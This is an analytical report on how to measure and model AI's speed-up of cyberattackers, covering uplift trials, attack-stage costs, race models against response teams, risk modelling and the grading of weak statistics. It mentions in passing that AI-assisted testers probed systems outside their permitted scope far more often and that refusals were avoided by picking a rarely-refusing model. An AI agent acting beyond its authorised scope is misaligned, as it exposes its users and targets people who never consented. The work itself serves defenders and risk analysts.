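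How much a study needs active defenders depends on which stage of an attack it measures. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though they acknowledge that such tests cost far more and depend on how good the defenders are. Using a passive target seriously distorts a test of breaking into a network, but hardly matters when the attacker is reading LinkedIn, which the company can't see happening. Scanning falls in between, because it leaves traces. In Yu and colleagues' study, testers with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the area they had permission to test, compared with eight by testers without it. Criminals don't care about permission, but an agent that probes everything within reach may expose the person using it, so researchers should count how many probes the target could have noticed.

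Refusals may also matter less in phishing than in break-ins. The models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to research a person, and they would usually write a phishing email if asked simply for an "email". In RAND's trial, the people who met refusals were attempting break-ins. Yu and colleagues avoided most refusals by choosing a DeepSeek model that seldom interrupted authorised testing. Because developers keep changing their safeguards, researchers should still report every refusal and how much time was lost to it.

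Skill in using AI is harder to control for. One practitioner expected little benefit for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI tools. A trial that gives people an unfamiliar agent for one day therefore probably understates what a committed criminal would gain. Researchers can train all participants first, or measure their skill with AI and balance it between the groups.

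Models will keep improving after any study, as RAND found when it retested its challenges with newer agents. Repeating a whole trial for every new model is impractical, because each repeat needs new participants. But the times of people working without AI should change more slowly, so researchers could reuse those times, keep the same task and scoring, and recruit only a new AI group. This would lose some of the protection of random assignment, because the two groups would come from different years, but it would still be far better than applying an old speed-up figure to a new model.

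### Real attackers can't be randomised

No trial can directly measure how much AI speeds up real attackers. Researchers cannot assign extortion gangs to work without AI, and criminals differ from hired testers in what they risk, what they earn and how long they are willing to wait. Several partial substitutes can show whether a trial's result is roughly right, and each has different weaknesses.

Professional red teams do realistic work for clients and often record their hours. A firm could randomly choose which projects use an AI agent, then compare the hours its staff spent on reconnaissance with and without it. The targets would be real, but unlike most attackers, red teams work under contract and have no reason to fear arrest.

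Staged exercises allow closer observation. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days inside a simulated company network. The organisers recorded keystrokes, commands and network traffic, so they could time each step of an attack without relying on anyone's memory. The experiments studied cognitive biases, but the same set-up would suit a trial of AI. With 20 people split into two groups, and σ = 1, such a trial could reliably detect only speed-ups of about 3.5 times or more. If each person worked both with and without AI, with the same correlation of 0.5, it could detect speed-ups of about 1.9 times or more.

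Logs that investigators seize or recover come from real criminals, unlike data from exercises. Timestamps in logs like those Talos recovered could show how long a step took. But such logs are a poor sample because they come disproportionately from careless attackers, and they seldom show how long the same person took before using AI. RAND recommends a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. With enough cases, analysts could look for people who started using AI partway through the records and compare their earlier and later attacks.

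Companies also create natural experiments when they release products in stages. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers make more use of these releases. If a developer opens a new agent to one region a month before another for reasons unrelated to crime, investigators could compare the pace of attacks by groups in each region. The comparison would be weak, because attackers can hide their location or use another company's model.

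Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. If a trial of testers gave S = 1.5, red-team records gave 1.4 and a handful of criminal logs gave 1.7, together they would make a fairly good case, even though a sceptic could find flaws in each.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Some details of such a study would help attackers, but readers can interpret the speed-up figure without most of them. Heiding and colleagues kept their final prompt secret but published the times, the number of hand-written profiles and the models they used.

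| Item | Publish | May withhold |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number in each group, experience, skill with AI, method of assignment | Names and employers |
| Task | Start, finish line, time limit, type and number of targets | Identity of the targets, answer key |
| AI | Model, version, dates, connected tools, refusals | Prompts and the agent's code |
| Baseline | Tools and AI features available without the agent, known rule-breaking | Details of the monitoring |
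| Times | Survival curves, number unfinished, clock or labour time, time spent building tools | Individual logs |
| Quality | Completeness and errors in each group | The findings themselves |
| Result | S or time saved, with its interval and the smallest effect the trial could detect | Nothing |

If the model is unreleased, its developer may not want to name it. Publishing its score on a public test would at least let readers judge how capable it was.

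Withheld material still needs an independent check. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which the public gets enough information to interpret the result and approved specialists see the rest. An outside statistician could then rerun the analysis on the confidential data to check the published figure. The *Principles and Guidelines* rank this kind of verification above only disclosing what the researchers did, and rank repeating the study with new participants higher still.

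Much of what publishers leave out isn't sensitive. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that AI developers often don't report whether people had a day or a week for a task, a detail that wouldn't help an attacker.

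## How much would a real speed-up change the risk?

Suppose a careful study found that AI cuts attackers' reconnaissance time by 40%. If reconnaissance takes 20% of an attack's total time, the whole attack becomes 8% shorter (40% of 20%). A gang that used to spend 100 hours attacking the manufacturer would now spend 92, so S for the whole attack is only 1.09.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor S and leaves the rest alone, then

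overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole attack can get. Even instant reconnaissance would save the gang only 20 of its 100 hours, making the attack 1.25 times as fast overall.

A true "4x" speed-up shrinks in the same way if it applies only to active work. Attackers may also have to wait for a clerk to open an email or for the office to empty. If half of the 100 hours is waiting and AI makes the other half four times faster, the attack takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 hours, and S is 1.6. An agent that works through the night might remove some of the waiting. If it halved the waiting, the attack would take 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 hours, and S would be 2.7.

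### What each stage costs

The 20% is a plausible share. In a Google DeepMind study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's offensive security specialists to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The specialists had to assume that a Google expert of middling skill did the work without AI. They estimated the days of labour and other expenses for each of seven stages, and the researchers converted the labour into dollars at $500,000 a year.

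On average, reconnaissance took 19.2% of an attack's resources and weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious software, took 35.9%. The averages for the seven stages add up to about 100%, so they seem to cover all 13 attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the attacks and weaponisation in nine. If AI made both stages four times faster, that would save about 41% of the total, so S would be 1.7.

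These figures are shares of cost, and a stage with high labour costs may still take little time. They are also estimates for some of the most damaging attacks in history, and a single case can change the averages. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average share of the last stage, in which attackers carry out their objective, falls from 17.6% to 11%. A modeller studying ordinary extortion gangs should treat 20% as a starting point and also try 10% and 40%.

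More broadly, the study argues that AI could sharply reduce the time and skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack, which have kept complex attacks out of most groups' reach. When the researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. That conclusion applied to the models of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. The researchers also propose comparing how long an AI and a human take on each bottleneck, but the test results they publish are solve rates. The study is therefore good evidence of where attackers spend their resources, but only weak evidence of how much AI saves them.

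### The race with the response team

Attackers mostly do reconnaissance and weaponisation before the break-in, so speeding up these stages makes an attack less work without leaving the victim less time to respond. To prevent the theft, the response team must shut the attackers out between first access and the theft. Let A be the average time the attackers need from first access to the theft, and R the average time the team needs from first access to shut them out.

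In the simplest model, both times are random and follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long the attack or the response has already lasted. If A and R are in minutes, the attackers' chance of finishing in any given minute is about 1/A, and the team's is about 1/R. The odds that the attackers finish first are therefore 1/A to 1/R, which is the same as R to A:

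chance that the attackers finish first = R / (R + A)

Suppose AI cuts A from four hours to one.

| Average response time (R) | Attackers' chance, A = 4 h | Attackers' chance, A = 1 h | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11% | 33% | 3.0 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 48 hours | 92% | 98% | 1.06 |

The speed-up multiplies the attackers' odds by four in every row, from 1:8 to 1:2, from 1:1 to 4:1 and from 12:1 to 48:1. But against a slow team, the attackers' chance of winning rises little because they were already winning nearly every race. In 2017, Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders and shut down the application they were using (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). With a response that slow, the speed-up raises the attackers' chance from 99.8% to 99.9% under the formula.

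Risk rises most in percentage points, from 33% to 67%, for a team that averages two hours to respond. The fastest teams face the largest relative increase. A team that averages 30 minutes would have to cut that to seven and a half minutes to return to its old risk.

A company has to measure R from the break-in, but many organisations count their response time from the first alert. If the alert comes ten hours after the break-in on average, a 30-minute response time means an R of ten and a half hours, and attackers who need four hours succeed more than 70% of the time.

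Faster reconnaissance matters more when a flaw has just been announced, because attackers still have to find out which companies run the affected software before those companies patch it.

### How far the formula can be trusted

There is some evidence for the exponential assumption, though not much. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* analyses experiments from the 1990s with students as attackers, and divides an attacker's work into three phases. In the learning phase, success is unlikely because the attacker doesn't know enough yet. In the standard phase, the attacker uses known methods to achieve most of the break-ins, and the times between them are roughly exponentially distributed. In the innovative phase, the attacker has run out of known methods. The assumption therefore fits an attacker who is already competent and still has known methods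 to try.

A single exponential distribution doesn't fit all real thefts. If theft times were exponential with the two-day median that Unit 42 reports, the fastest quarter would finish within about 20 hours, but in Unit 42's cases they finished within 72 minutes. Real attackers are a mixture of fast and slow groups, so a modeller should model each group separately instead of using one average.

An exponential attack time also means that after three hours inside the network, the gang is no closer to finishing than when it arrived. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) avoids this by giving the attacker several steps to complete before a defender returns at a random time. If a four-hour attack consists of four steps averaging an hour each, the attackers must finish all four before the defender returns, and their chance of doing so is (R/(R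 + 1))⁴.

*Defense in Depth* (2019) goes further and assumes that each stage takes a fixed time and that defenders are equally likely to notice the attack at any moment, so the chance of finishing unnoticed is e^(−A/R). The three versions produce very different results for the same fourfold speed-up.

| Average response time (R) | One random time | Four random steps | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
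| 30 minutes | 11% → 33% | 1.2% → 20% | 0.03% → 14% |
| 4 hours | 50% → 80% | 41% → 78% | 37% → 78% |
| 48 hours | 92% → 98% | 92% → 98% | 92% → 98% |

The choice of version hardly matters when defenders are slow, but when they are fast, the same "4x" speed-up multiplies the attackers' chance of success by 3, 16 or about 400, depending on the version. A modeller who has verified the speed-up can therefore still get the risk badly wrong by choosing the wrong distribution. The version with steps is probably the most realistic of the three, and it can also represent AI that helps with only part of the intrusion. Against a four-hour team, making one of the four steps four times faster raises the attackers' chance from 41% to 48%, while making all four steps that much faster raises it to 78%.

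The average response time may also be misleading. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analysed 60,767 incidents at one large organisation and found that most were routine while a few took orders of magnitude more effort to resolve. Effort isn't the same as elapsed time, but response times could have a similar shape. Suppose a team takes half an hour to deal with each of 90% of intrusions and 35.5 hours for each of the rest. Its average is four hours, for which the simple formula gives 50% before the speed-up and 80% after it. If the attackers' times are still exponential, the correct figures are 21% and 45%.

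There may also be a delay between detecting an attack and stopping it, which faster detection can't remove. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of automated defence, includes this delay. If disconnecting the affected machines always takes 30 minutes, attackers who average four hours will finish before the disconnection 12% of the time, even if the alert is instant. Attackers who average one hour will do so 39% of the time. Once attackers are that fast, a company gains more by shortening the 30 minutes than by improving detection.

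Finally, the formula assumes that the two times are independent, but working faster may make attackers easier to notice. In Yu and colleagues' study, testers with AI made far more attempts on systems outside their permitted area than testers without it. If a fourfold speed-up also made attackers noticeable enough to halve the team's response time from four hours to two, their chance would rise from 50% to 67% instead of 80%.

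### Would faster attackers attack more often?

A gang that finishes each job in a quarter of the time could take on four times as many victims, but only if its working time is what limits it. Murphy and Stone argue that this is broadly the case because vulnerable companies are plentiful. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Skilled attackers are much scarcer, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills. If AI replaces some of that skilled labour, companies that weren't worth a criminal's time would become worth attacking.

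Criminals have plenty of poorly defended companies to attack, but that doesn't mean they are short of time. Something else could be limiting them, and research on online fraud suggests that it often is. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stealing a bank password is much easier than emptying the account, because banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer. Thieves therefore need money mules, who receive the stolen money, send it on in a form that nobody can reverse, and bear the loss when the bank takes back the first transfer.

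*Phishing and Money Mules* concludes that recruiting mules is the bottleneck, which would also explain why stolen passwords sell so cheaply. Suppose a gang has time for 10 frauds a month and enough mules for 12. AI that makes its work four times faster would give it time for 40, but it could complete only 12, an increase of 20%. Stealing passwords faster would mostly add to a stock that is already too large.

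The same pattern appears in other kinds of crime. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews studies of spam and underground markets and finds that accounts, traffic and infrastructure are cheap and easy to expand, while ways to collect payment are scarce. A handful of banks handled the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements, and spammers could replace an internet domain far more easily than a bank.

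These findings come mainly from fraud and spam, and they apply only partly to extortion. Ransom payments in cryptocurrency are irreversible, so gangs have less need of money mules, but they still need victims who are willing to pay. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017. Murphy and Stone report that it caused more than $4 billion in losses, but that victims sent only about $250,000 to the attackers' Bitcoin address. A shortage of paying victims can therefore limit what criminals earn without limiting the harm they do, and it does not protect against states that want to spy or sabotage.

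The effect of a speed-up on the number of attacks thus depends on the type of attacker. A crew that breaks into companies by hand and has more potential targets than it can handle could conceivably carry out four times as many attacks. Bank fraud limited by the supply of money mules might barely increase until the criminals find another way to cash out. AI might help them find one, but a measured speed-up in reconnaissance or hacking wouldn't show whether it can.

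### SaferAI's risk model

The most detailed public attempt to combine such effects comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

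The researchers built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one, they first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then how those factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve certain hacking tasks from two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security expert, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

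The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results show how uncertain the total is. This lets a modeller enter a doubtful speed-up as a range instead of a single number.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This makes a speed-up figure harder to use, because faster work directly affects the number of attempts, which is one of those quantities.

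The experts' arguments about the number of attempted attacks resembled the economists' debate about bottlenecks. Some experts expected a large increase because the most time-consuming work is technical, such as finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, and AI can shorten it drastically. Others doubted that gangs would want to carry out many more attacks, since each one attracts attention. Some also thought the hardest part of entering the ransomware business wasn't technical. The ransomware group LockBit, for instance, had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit.

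The experts also discussed whether speed helps an intruder gain an administrator's rights. One argument was that this step carries a high risk of detection, so getting through it quickly should help. The other was that speed matters much less against automated defences. Both can be right, because speed helps only the intruders that the software misses. If software stops 70% of intruders at once and a four-hour team deals with the rest, the fourfold speed-up raises the attackers' overall chance of success from 15% to 24%. Against the team alone, their chance rises from 50% to 80%.

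Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their results support that advice. On the one scenario that both humans and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' figures for quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, the AI of 2025 appeared to *reduce* the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The method also contributed, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date, since they rest on test results from 2025. The model's structure is more useful than its totals, because a modeller using it has to decide which factor a speed-up belongs in.

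### One figure, several places to put it

That decision can matter more than the speed-up. In an invented baseline, 200 gangs each attempt five attacks a year. They get into 40% of their targets and then beat the response team in half of those cases, so 20% of attacks succeed. Each success costs the victim $500,000, so the expected loss is $100 million a year.

| How the modeller uses the figure | Change in the model | Expected loss per year |
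|---|---|---|
| "40% faster recon", with gangs limited by their own time | Attempts × 1.09 | $109 million |
| "4x", with cashing out limiting growth to 20% | Attempts × 1.2 | $120 million |
| "4x" in the race with a four-hour response team | Success from 20% to 32% | $160 million |
| "4x", with gangs limited by their own time | Attempts × 4 | $400 million |
| "4x" multiplied into both attempts and success | Attempts × 4, success from 20% to 80% | $1.6 billion |

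The last row counts the speed-up twice, which makes attackers look 16 times more dangerous. It also implies that they beat the response team every time and get into twice as many companies as before, which working faster doesn't explain. A real speed-up can affect both factors, but the modeller has to work out each effect separately. If labour and clock time both fell by a factor of four and nothing else limited the gangs, the loss would be 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as large, or $640 million.

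Murray and colleagues took some care to avoid this mistake. In several scenarios, they set the probability of successful reconnaissance at 100%, because an attack can't begin without it. A gang that fails at reconnaissance makes fewer attempts, and a gang that does it well has a better chance at later steps. By that logic, "40% faster recon" would affect the number of attempts, while "more accurate recon" would affect the probability of success.

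A multiplier also can't raise a probability above 100%. In the small-company scenario, the baseline chance of moving successfully from one machine to others is 65%, so it can't be multiplied by four. Even an AI that made this step certain to succeed would multiply the total risk by only 1.54.

### When defenders get faster too

Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' use of AI because they expect attackers to adopt it sooner. That is reasonable for a first model, but it makes the result an estimate of what happens if defenders don't adopt AI. The race formula depends only on the ratio between the attackers' and defenders' times, so if AI made both sides four times faster, the attackers' chance of winning wouldn't change.

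Defenders have to speed up their whole response to get that benefit, and Amdahl's law applies to them too. Suppose the manufacturer's four-hour response is one hour of analysis and three hours of waiting for a manager to approve disconnecting a server. AI that makes the analysis four times faster cuts the response to three and a quarter hours, an overall speed-up of 1.23. Against attackers who now need one hour, the company's risk of losing the race falls only from 80% to 76%. If the company instead let the team disconnect servers without approval and bought no AI, the response would take one hour and the risk would fall to 50%.

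In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined nine established arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. The time an attack takes is one of the defenders' advantages, while bureaucracy and the need for reliable systems are among their disadvantages. He found no single answer to which side AI will favour. Murphy and Stone add that the answer would be of little use to many companies, because a firm that is slow to install ordinary patches is unlikely to adopt AI defences quickly. An audit at Equifax had recommended automated patching years before the theft, and the company still hadn't acted on it when the attackers arrived. A risk model should therefore use different defender speed-ups for different kinds of company, just as it should use different attacker speed-ups for different kinds of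 attacker.

More attacks can also slow defenders down. Suppose a team can handle ten incidents a day and receives two. If both arrivals and handling times are random, the standard queueing formula gives an average of three hours per incident, including the wait. If attackers send four times as many, the average rises to 12 hours. The chance that a four-hour attack succeeds then goes from 43% to 75%, although no attack has become faster.

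A team can prepare for a growing number of incidents without AI. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* describes an organisation where the most laborious incidents took up a shrinking share of the effort over six years. The researchers calculated that the time saved could let the same number of staff cope with very rapid growth in incidents.

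## How should a risk model treat a figure with no published method?

Those calculations started from a known speed-up. More often, a risk modeller has only a headline figure, such as "4x faster", and no way to check it. Either ignoring the figure or copying it into the model can lead to a bad decision. It is better to trace the figure to its origin, grade it, and find out whether it fits any input of the model. If it does, the modeller can work out how far it should move the estimate and whether that would change what the company does.

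### Tracing the figure to its origin

In 2025, the security press circulated a statistic about AI in ransomware attacks. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had powered 80.83% of some 2,800 attacks, and added that the figure "isn't theoretical". *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (Security Boulevard, 2025) said attackers used AI "80.8% of the time". TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

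All three took the number from one working paper, so a modeller should count them as one source. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) analysed 2,811 ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company. The body of the paper attributes 80.83% of the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", meaning gangs that supposedly use AI in some way, but the summary reads "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

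The paper has no section on method, but its tables show where the percentage came from. The 2,272 "AI" attacks are all the attacks that eight gangs carried out in 2024, so Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a gang they had labelled as AI-enabled. The total of 2,811 equals the 2024 attacks of ten gangs, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, so it seems to leave out every other ransomware gang. All ten appear in a table of "AI Associated" gangs, so by that table's labels the share would be 100%.

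The evidence for the labels is weak. Four of the eight gangs account for 61% of the 2,811 attacks, and for these four Siegel and colleagues cite advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of these advisories mentions AI. For another gang, Akira, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page predicting that it would use AI in 2025. FunkSec is the only gang for which they cite a source whose title describes the gang as powered by AI, and it carried out 74 of the attacks (2.6%). They also give WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

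Security researchers noticed the paper in October 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs it discusses, calling the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its claims about them untrue. Gooding reports that MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. TechRadar describes this as a forced withdrawal, but MIT Sloan announced a revision, not a retraction. According to an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the article no longer refers to a working paper that "is being updated following recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it".

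Someone who read only the earlier articles would have found three publications in agreement and no sign of a problem. The problem appears only in the original, where a reader can find it with little more than addition. This doesn't show that ransomware gangs seldom use AI, because we can't infer the true share from a badly counted one.

Sometimes a modeller can't find a figure's origin, as happened with "40% faster recon". The modeller should record the origin as unknown, so that a colleague who comes across the figure next year doesn't mistake it for new evidence.

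### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services have long had to use reports they can't fully check. *STANAG 2511*, from Dragos, reproduces the definitions in NATO's 2003 standard, which gives each report two grades. A letter from A to E grades the source's reliability, based on its record, and F means its reliability can't be judged. A number from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable") grades the information itself, and 6 means its truth can't be judged. SANS, a security training organisation, presents a version of this scheme, the Admiralty System, for evaluating sources and their information.

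Officers have to set the two grades independently, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. To give a 1, they must also be certain that the information comes from a different source than the existing reports. Three articles about the same working paper don't meet that requirement. The averages that CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest published for breakout time come closer, because each company used records of its own customers' incidents.

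Under this scheme, "40% faster recon" is an F6. Unit 42's report contains two claims that need separate grades. Unit 42 has a long record of investigating break-ins, so B ("usually reliable") seems fair for the source. Its measurement that the fastest quarter of thefts finished within 72 minutes might be a 2 ("probably true"). The claim that AI made attackers four times faster is a 4 ("doubtful"), because it fits badly with a median that hardly moved.

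*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) reports experiments in which intelligence officers using the standard procedure failed to distinguish facts from interpretations. Contrary to the doctrine, the officers also gave more weight to the credibility of the information than to the reliability of its source. That habit could be risky with speed-up figures, since a number may come to seem credible only because many people have repeated it.

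A modeller can't learn much from the letters and numbers about how somebody produced a figure. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation to record this, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. "4x faster" has a numeral and part of a unit. Spread is the margin of error, assessment is a judgement of the figure, such as "optimistic", and pedigree describes how people arrived at the number.

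PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, publishes guidance on the method. Its example, from emissions monitoring, scores a number from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria. The illustrative scores below apply that scale to three figures a modeller might use for AI's effect on the speed of a gang's intrusion. Another assessor could reasonably change some scores by a point.

| Criterion | "40% faster recon" | Unit 42's "4x faster" | RAND's 2.2 for novices |
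|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close it is to the quantity wanted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Empirical basis | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rigour of the method | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Validation against independent data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total as a share of 16 | 0% | 44% | 50% |

The last two totals are close, although RAND compared people with and without AI and Unit 42 did not. Unit 42 gains enough points for its records of real crimes to offset the missing comparison in the total, but those records can't replace the comparison in a model that needs the effect of AI. A modeller should therefore look at each row rather than rely on the total, and be wary of any figure with a low proxy score. PBL's guidance recommends asking several experts for scores and shows how to display their disagreement instead of hiding it in an average.

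PBL's guidance also compares the strength of each number with its influence on the result. A weak number does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. A company that takes two days on average to shut intruders out will usually be too late whether or not attackers speed up, so its modeller can use a rough value for S and spend the time on something else. For a company that averages two hours, S may be the most important uncertain number in the model.

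### Does the figure fit any input?

Some figures don't fit any input in the model, however reliable their source. "40% faster recon" doesn't affect whether a response team can stop an intruder in time, because that time is counted from first access, after the reconnaissance is done. It could affect the number of attacks, but to estimate that, the modeller must know which meaning of 40% applies and how much of a gang's time goes into reconnaissance. Hack The Box's "2–3x" is about success in puzzles, so it can't be used to estimate either response outcomes or the number of attacks.

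The 80% figure would be hard to use in a risk model even if Siegel and colleagues had counted it well, because the share of attacks that involve AI doesn't measure how much the AI helped. If 80% of attackers used AI and it saved each of them 5% of their time, the average saving across all attackers would be 4%. If it saved them 75%, the average would be 60%. Both are compatible with "80% AI-driven".

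If a figure doesn't match any of the model's inputs, the modeller should leave it out and record why. Using it for the closest input would change the result without adding information.

### How far should "4x" move the estimate?

Suppose a publisher claims that AI makes a gang's intrusion "4x faster", which is a quantity the risk model uses, but gives no method. The modeller can use Bayes' rule to combine the claim with what they already believed. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

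Before seeing the claim, the modeller thinks S is around 1.3, with a 90% range from 0.6 to 3.0. Values below 1 mean AI slows attackers down. This corresponds to a normal distribution for ln S with mean ln 1.3 and standard deviation 0.5.

The modeller then needs an error for the claim. An error of 1.0 on the log scale means that the true value lies within a factor of 2.7 of the claim about two thirds of the time. The speed-ups in ReliaQuest's data differed by far more than that, depending on the statistic, so a reader who doesn't know which statistic a publisher used has to allow for such differences.

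The new estimate is an average of the old belief and the claim, with each weighted by one over its squared error:

new ln S = (ln 1.3 / 0.5² + ln 4 / 1.0²) / (1 / 0.5² + 1 / 1.0²) = 0.49

This gives S = 1.6, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 3.4. The claim has one fifth of the weight, so it moves the estimate only a little. If the same "4x" came from a well-documented study with an error of 0.3, it would have about three quarters of the weight, and the estimate would rise to 3.0, with a range from 1.9 to 4.5.

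The initial belief is the weak point of the method, because different modellers can start from different values. A colleague who started at S = 2 with the same uncertainty would end at 2.3 after the undocumented claim and at 3.3 after the documented one. The documented claim brings the two modellers' estimates close together, at 3.0 and 3.3, while the undocumented claim leaves them almost as far apart as they were. Both modellers should publish their initial beliefs so that readers can see how much of each estimate came from the claim.

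Double counting can do more damage than a poor starting point. If the first modeller found the undocumented claim in five articles and treated them as independent evidence, the estimate would rise from 1.6 to 2.4, and the range would narrow to between 1.4 and 4.2. The modeller would be more confident in a higher estimate, even though four of the articles added no new evidence.

Companies also choose which figures to publish. Suppose AI makes attackers 1.5 times as fast, and 20 companies each measure this with a standard error of 0.5 on the natural log scale. The highest of their 20 results will typically be about 3.8. If only the company with that result publishes, the public sees "almost 4x faster", even though nobody was dishonest and the average result was about right.

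The modeller can allow for selective publication. Suppose so many companies are looking for speed-ups that a striking figure is bound to appear, and that none of them publishes anything below 3x. A published figure above 3x is then expected, whatever the true speed-up. With the original starting point and an error of 1.0, a published "4x" would slightly lower the estimate, from 1.3 to about 1.2, because a large true speed-up would more often have produced a figure well above 4x. Real companies don't follow such a neat rule, so the exact result doesn't matter much. But a figure from a company that would also have published a disappointing result deserves more weight than the same figure from one that wouldn't.

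### Would it change the decision?

Changing an estimate from 1.3 to 1.6 matters only if somebody would act differently as a result. Suppose the attackers and the manufacturer's response team both take four hours on average. The manufacturer is considering software that disconnects machines at night without human approval, and has calculated that the software is worth buying if the attackers' chance of finishing first is above 70%.

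With equal times, the race formula gives the attackers a chance of winning of S/(S + 1), which is 50% when S is 1. The chance exceeds 70% when S is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The company therefore only needs to know whether S is above 2.33, not whether it is 3 or 4.

| Evidence | Central estimate of S | Chance that S is above 2.33 | Attackers' average chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
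| Initial belief only | 1.3 | 12% | 56% |
| Undocumented "4x" | 1.6 | 21% | 62% |
| The same claim counted five times | 2.4 | 55% | 70% |
| Documented "4x" | 3.0 | 83% | 75% |

If the software's benefit grows in proportion to the attackers' chance, the company should use the last column to decide. It would buy the software after the documented study but not after the undocumented claim. If it counted the same claim five times, the average would rise to just over 70%, and it would buy the software because it had mistaken one source for five.

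In some decisions, one mistake costs much more than the other. Suppose that buying the software unnecessarily would waste $1 million, but that going without it when S is above 2.33 would cost the company $5 million more than buying it. The company should then buy if the chance that S exceeds 2.33 is more than one in six, or about 17%. That chance is 12% under the initial belief, which is too low to justify buying, but the undocumented claim raises it to 21%. An undocumented figure can therefore justifiably change a decision, even when the modeller thinks it is probably wrong. Allowing for selective publication, though, would lower the chance to about 9%, so the modeller has to consider where the figure came from before using it this way.

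### Ranges, bounds and stress tests

Some modellers will be uncomfortable assigning an error to a claim they know so little about. The simplest alternative is to exclude the figure, which is right if it fits none of the model's inputs. If it does fit one, excluding it leaves that input at its previous value, and a modeller who never entered a speed-up has in effect assumed S = 1.

A wide range reflects the uncertainty in S better. If S is between 0.8 and 3.4, the attackers' chance of beating a four-hour team is between 44% and 77%. A Monte Carlo simulation like SaferAI's can show how much of the uncertainty in the total comes from S. But the modeller still has to choose the shape of the distribution, and that choice can look more scientific than it is.

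The economist Charles Manski has argued for a stricter approach, in which researchers report only the bounds that follow from the data and from assumptions they can defend. Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but convince fewer people. In the manufacturer's case, a modeller who assumes only that AI doesn't slow attackers down can say that their chance is between 50% and 100%. If at least one of their four hours goes into copying files over a connection that AI can't speed up, the attack still takes at least an hour, and the upper bound falls to 80%.

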